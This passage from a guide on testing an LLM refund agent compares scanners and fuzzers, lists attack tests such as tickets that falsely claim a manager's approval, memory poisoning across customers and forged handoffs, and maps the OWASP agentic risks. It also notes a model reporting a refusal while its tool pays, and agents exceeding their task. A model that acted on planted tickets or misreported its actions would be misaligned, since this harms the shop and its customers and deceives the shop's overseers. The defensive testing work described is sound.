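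The code was different too. The 22 samples came from a collection of typical agent flaws, whereas Langflow is a large application in which data passes through many functions. Agent Audit doesn't track data from one function to the next.

An earlier comparison supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith, a static analysis program, on their 20 agents. It found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. In many of the false alarms, users could not control the value that reached the dangerous operation, or the builder had already added a check that LLMSmith did not recognise.

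Tests that run the agent can also miss flaws. None of the 30 starting messages that AgentFuzz generated for Aider reached a dangerous operation, while Agent Audit found three real flaws in it. The shop should therefore use both kinds of test.

In each of these papers, the researchers' own program came first in their own comparison. An independent test on agents that none of them had chosen would be a fairer basis for choosing between the programs. Meanwhile, the shop can interpret their results like this:

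| Method | A finding means | A clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Somebody has declared this power | Nobody has declared such a power |
| Code scan | The code contains a suspicious pattern | The scanner did not recognise any of its patterns |
| Running test | The flaw can occur under these conditions | These attempts failed with this model and these settings |

### Tests for the refund assistant

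The shop's own tests should check the rules enforced by the code separately from the model's behaviour. To test the code, a developer can call a tool directly or replace the model with a program that returns prepared tool calls. If the developer asked the real model to request 4,000 euros and the model refused, the test would not show whether the ceiling works.

| Test | Safe result | Repetitions |
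|---|---|---|
| Direct call to refund 4,000 euros | The tool refuses | One per release |
| Prepared reply with a refund that needs approval and a confirmation email | No email before the employee decides | One per release |
| Program stops just after a payment and restarts | The customer receives one payment | One per release |
| Ticket that falsely claims a manager's approval | No refund without a recorded return | Many |
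| Ticket that asks about another customer's order | No payment, and no order details in the reply | Many |
| False note in one customer's ticket, then a ticket from another customer | The second case is unaffected | Many |

The developers should check the result in a test version of the payment system, because the model may write that it has refused a refund even though the tool has paid it.

Tests of the model need many repetitions because the same ticket can lead to different replies. Suppose the shop sends the ticket with the false approval 20 times and the assistant never pays. If the attack works with probability p, the chance of 20 safe results in a row is:

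(1 − p)²⁰

If a shop tries an attack on its agent 20 times and gets a safe result each time, the attack may still work fairly often. When an attack has a 14% chance of working on each try, there is still about a 5% chance of 20 safe results in a row. The shop therefore can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that the attack works about one time in seven. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need about 300 safe results in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to that wording, and a real attacker can try others. It is usually less work to enforce the rule in code, where the shop can check it with one test.

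The shop should also test its limits on turns and spending. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) describes a fuzzer that tries to make agents use excessive resources. The fuzzer found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

### The OWASP list as a checklist

Automated tests cover only the risks for which somebody has written a rule or a test. A checklist can remind the shop of others. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten entries, most of them with a real incident. The questions and checks below apply the entries to the refund assistant:

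| Entry | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Can a ticket give the assistant a new goal? | Repeated running tests |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Can it do harm with permitted tools, such as many small refunds? | Prepared tool calls |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Can it act for the wrong customer? | Direct calls with another customer's order |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Could somebody have altered a library or an MCP server? | Lock file and configuration scan |
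| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Can it run code that the shop did not write? | Code scan, and a check that the SDK's shell is off |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Can one customer's text affect a later case? | Tests across two sessions |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Does it accept false information in a handoff? | A prepared false handoff |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Can one wrong record cause many wrong refunds? | A wrong account in a test order |
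| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Do employees approve a well-written false request? | Planted requests for test orders |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Would anyone notice and stop it if it exceeded its task? | Log review and a practice shutdown |

The last two rows show why the list is useful. Agent Audit has rules for all ten entries, but code analysis can't determine whether an employee reads an approval request carefully.

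The entries also overlap. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from excessive privileges, which are also central to the third entry. The number of entries an agent passes is therefore a poor score. None of the ten titles mentions logging or ownership, so the shop should add questions about its audit log and register.

OWASP also has a top ten for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition in September that draws on thousands of real incidents and links its entries to the agentic list. Excessive agency, which means giving the model too much freedom, is now third, which supports starting an assessment with what the agent is able to do.

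### Which risks have researchers studied least?

Published tests are also a poor guide to which risks matter most, because researchers have concentrated on some parts of an agent and neglected others. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They sorted the flaws by the part of the agent in which they arise:

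| Part of the agent | Examples | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt injection, attempts to bypass safety training | 56 | 66% |
| Reasoning and planning | Hidden triggers, altered goals | 35 | 41% |
| Interaction | False messages between agents | 24 | 28% |
| Action | Tool misuse, code injection, sandbox escape | 4 | 4.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers cover several parts. The figure for actions may be too low, since the review's table of flaw types cites nine different works under actions, which would be about 11% of 85. Either way, researchers have studied the text that enters an agent much more than what its tools then do.

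One likely reason is that prompt injection is easier to test. A researcher can do it by sending messages to a model's API, whereas testing a harmful action requires a complete agent with realistic tools. Only three of the papers focused on agents that run code, and the review found no method designed specifically to detect sandbox escapes.

The review covers work through 2025, and later work on agents' actions includes AgentLens and the resource tests. But much of this newer work concerns general flaws such as code injection, which cause the same harm in any company. Whether a refund is wrong depends on the shop's own rules, so the shop can't rely on public research to test for wrong refunds.

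### When should the shop assess an agent again?

An agent's risk can change even if its code stays the same. Dutta and Moharir call this authority drift and give examples such as broader credentials, longer memory and weaker approval requirements. A full assessment after every small change would be impractical, so the shop should repeat the parts that the change could affect:

| Change | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to repeat |
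|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The model may choose other tools or refuse less often | Repeated tests of the model |
| New instructions | A rule may have disappeared or gained a new meaning | Repeated tests of the model |
| New tool, or a new function in an existing one | The agent can take new paths | Ranking, scan and running tests |
| Broader permission or new credential | The same call can affect more data or money | Ranking, and direct calls to the connected system |
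| Weaker approval gate or higher limit | More actions happen without an employee | Ranking and tests of the gate |
| New data source or longer memory | Outside text can enter by another route or last longer | Repeated tests, including tests across sessions |
| New SDK or library version | Checks may run in a different order | Scan and tests of the code |
| Changed tool description on an MCP server | The model reads the description when it chooses a tool | Configuration scan and repeated tests |

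Some of these changes come from outside the shop. A supplier can switch to a newer model version, which the audit log would show. The operator of an MCP server can change a tool's description, which the shop can detect by comparing the server's current list of tools with a saved copy. Agent Audit includes a similar check against a saved baseline.

Agent Audit can also compare a scan with an earlier one and report only new findings, so developers don't have to read the same warnings after every release. The first scan still needs a full review, because later reports will leave out the flaws it found.

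Small changes to numbers are easy to overlook. Suppose a developer edits one line in the refund assistant's settings:

```
  refund_ceiling_euros: 200
- approval_above_euros: 100
+ approval_above_euros: 200
```

The approval gate still exists, but no refund can trigger it because `issue_refund` rejects anything above 200 euros. The 33 changes in the AgentRiskBOM experiment included removing an approval gate but not raising its threshold. The shop should therefore record limits as separate fields and require a review whenever one is raised.

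A change to one agent can also make another less safe. When release 31 gave the support agent `change_refund_account`, the refund assistant's model, instructions, tools and permissions all stayed the same, so a rule based only on changes to the refund assistant would not have triggered a new assessment. The shop should also reassess an agent whenever another program becomes able to change the data that the agent acts on. A test in which the support agent tried to change the account on another customer's order would have revealed the flaw before release.
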